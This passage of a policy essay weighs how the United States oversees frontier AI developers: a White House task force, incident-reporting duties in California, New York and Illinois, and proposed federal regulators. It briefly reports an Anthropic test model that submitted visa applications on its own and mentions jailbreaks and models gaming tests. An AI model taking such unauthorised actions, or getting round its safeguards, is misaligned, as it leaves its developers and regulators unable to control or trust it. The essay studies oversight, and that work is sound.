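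The auditors will start work a month before the companies have to finish the standards. Each company writes its own standards, so an auditor who checks only against them could pass a company whose standards are weak. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Outside certification had no measurable effect in the chemical industry, and the nuclear industry's self-regulation was backed by a regulator that could shut plants.

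Nobody on the task force that oversees the accord is independent of the president. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and its other leaders include a defence undersecretary, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson (first appointments reported in Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). They hold other demanding jobs and none is an AI scientist, so they need a strong technical agency to advise them. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the testing centre, which it calls an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

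In October, the task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. A test model from Anthropic that had submitted visa applications prompted this, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Michael is to build a reporting system that would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late reports. But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), and Trump has called the accord only "morally binding".

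Another weakness of a reporting system run by a defence official is that AI developers may hesitate to report embarrassing failures to it, because the Defense Department is a customer. American aviation dealt with a similar reluctance by having NASA collect reports instead of the pilots' regulator. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, so there is still time to choose a more neutral body to receive the reports.

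### What three states require

In the United States, only states have passed laws written to make the largest AI developers report safety incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). French and American nuclear operators have even less time to report their most urgent events.

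California's definition of an incident leaves out many near misses. A theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone may not count, although it could give the state a valuable warning. A model that files visa applications during testing would probably not count either, unless it deceived its developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe. European chemical law has a similar gap.

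The law does cover developers' internal use of their models, which product rules miss. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from such use. Officials will learn something about systems that the public never sees, but only what the companies have assessed.

New York's AI law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and even the smallest takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, so a fine will matter mainly for the bad publicity it brings. The state will also have a new AI office within its financial regulator, which has long experience of supervising companies but much less of testing models.

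Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, a law firm, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Because the audits are compulsory, companies at least can't stop them when the results are bad. But the audits will not help much unless somebody at the state can recognise a poor one, and none of the three states has a testing team like Britain's.

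Congress could also override the state laws. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would give the federal testing centre a basis in law, add safety rules for the most advanced models and pre-empt many state AI laws, according to Roll Call. A strong federal law would be better than three different state laws, because one expert agency is easier to staff. But if Congress replaced the state duties with voluntary ones, the country would lose its compulsory incident reports.

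### Who should regulate AI in the United States?

The largest gap in the United States is that no federal body can order a developer to hand over information or delay a release. To fill it, the law professor Cass Sunstein proposes a new agency in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). It would have perhaps five members and could investigate, demand regular reports, make rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review. Sunstein is unsure whether it should license models or whether AI companies should pay for it, and he calls the whole list of proposals tentative.

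Sunstein would like the commission to be independent, but the Supreme Court has made that difficult. In 1935, the Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal except for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. Congress used the same protection for many later agencies. In 2025, President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, without citing such a cause, and she sued. The Court has since ruled against such protection. Sunstein writes that independent agencies are now on "the constitutional garbage heap", except for the Federal Reserve (the central bank) and possibly a few others. He thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could still create an independent AI commission.

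The ruling concerns who can dismiss an agency's leaders, so Congress can still give an agency expert staff, steady funding and the power to fine companies or stop a release, and courts can still review its decisions. State agencies don't answer to the president. Sunstein also suggests that a president could publicly promise not to dismiss commissioners without cause. He admits that nobody could enforce the promise, and a president who badly wanted a model released might well break it.

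History suggests that a regulator can do good work without legal independence. The Food and Drug Administration was part of an ordinary government department when Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide, and France built most of its reactors under a regulator inside the industry ministry. But Kelsey's superiors supported her, and French officials had excellent experts to advise them. An American AI agency would need similar support and expertise, and it would depend on each new president appointing leaders willing to listen to its staff.

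In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls this a reasonable form but lists five unsolved problems.

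- Companies would fund the people who judge them, as banks paid the credit-rating agencies that misjudged risky debt before the 2008 financial crisis.
- The body would hold early access to every leading model, which would make it a prime target for spies.
- European and Asian allies may not trust an American body that industry pays for.
- Developers now grant testers access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and most people who can test these models work for companies.
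- Testing is an immature science, because models soon master the tests and a certificate can go out of date when a company updates its model.

Their main remedy is to let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but bar industry money from going to whoever defines what "safe" means. This addresses the conflict of interest better than the White House accord does. The move from a voluntary to a compulsory system matters even more. Until then, the body would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, which for years had no real penalties. Once the system was compulsory, the body could keep a model off the American market, a stronger sanction than the nuclear industry's own inspectors ever had. It would still need a government supervisor that understood AI. The SEC was not set up for that role, and the Court's ruling probably gives the president more control over the SEC too.

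*A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, by the economist James Broughel (2026), raises a different objection, which applies to both plans. It is about agencies that use AI in their own work, and it argues that if officials' incentives stay the same, extra capacity may produce better-looking justifications for their decisions rather than better decisions. It also warns that AI makes it easy to flood an agency with expert-sounding documents. When the American telecoms regulator proposed repealing its internet rules in 2017, nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments were fabricated, even before modern AI could write them. An AI regulator could face the same problem with safety cases, since a developer could use its own model to produce thousands of polished pages.

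Broughel is right that knowledge alone is not enough. The NRC's staff knew enough to want the Davis-Besse reactor shut in 2001, but the agency let it run. China's promotion rules seem to have reduced workplace deaths without adding any expertise. His argument is weaker, though, where even well-meaning officials know too little to make a good decision, as at Bhopal. A centre with $10 million to assess the world's leading AI companies is close to that position. Nick Caputo, the law scholar Broughel was answering, replies that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check what agencies do. They could do that only if agencies published their test results and reasons, and the American testing centre has stopped publishing its research.
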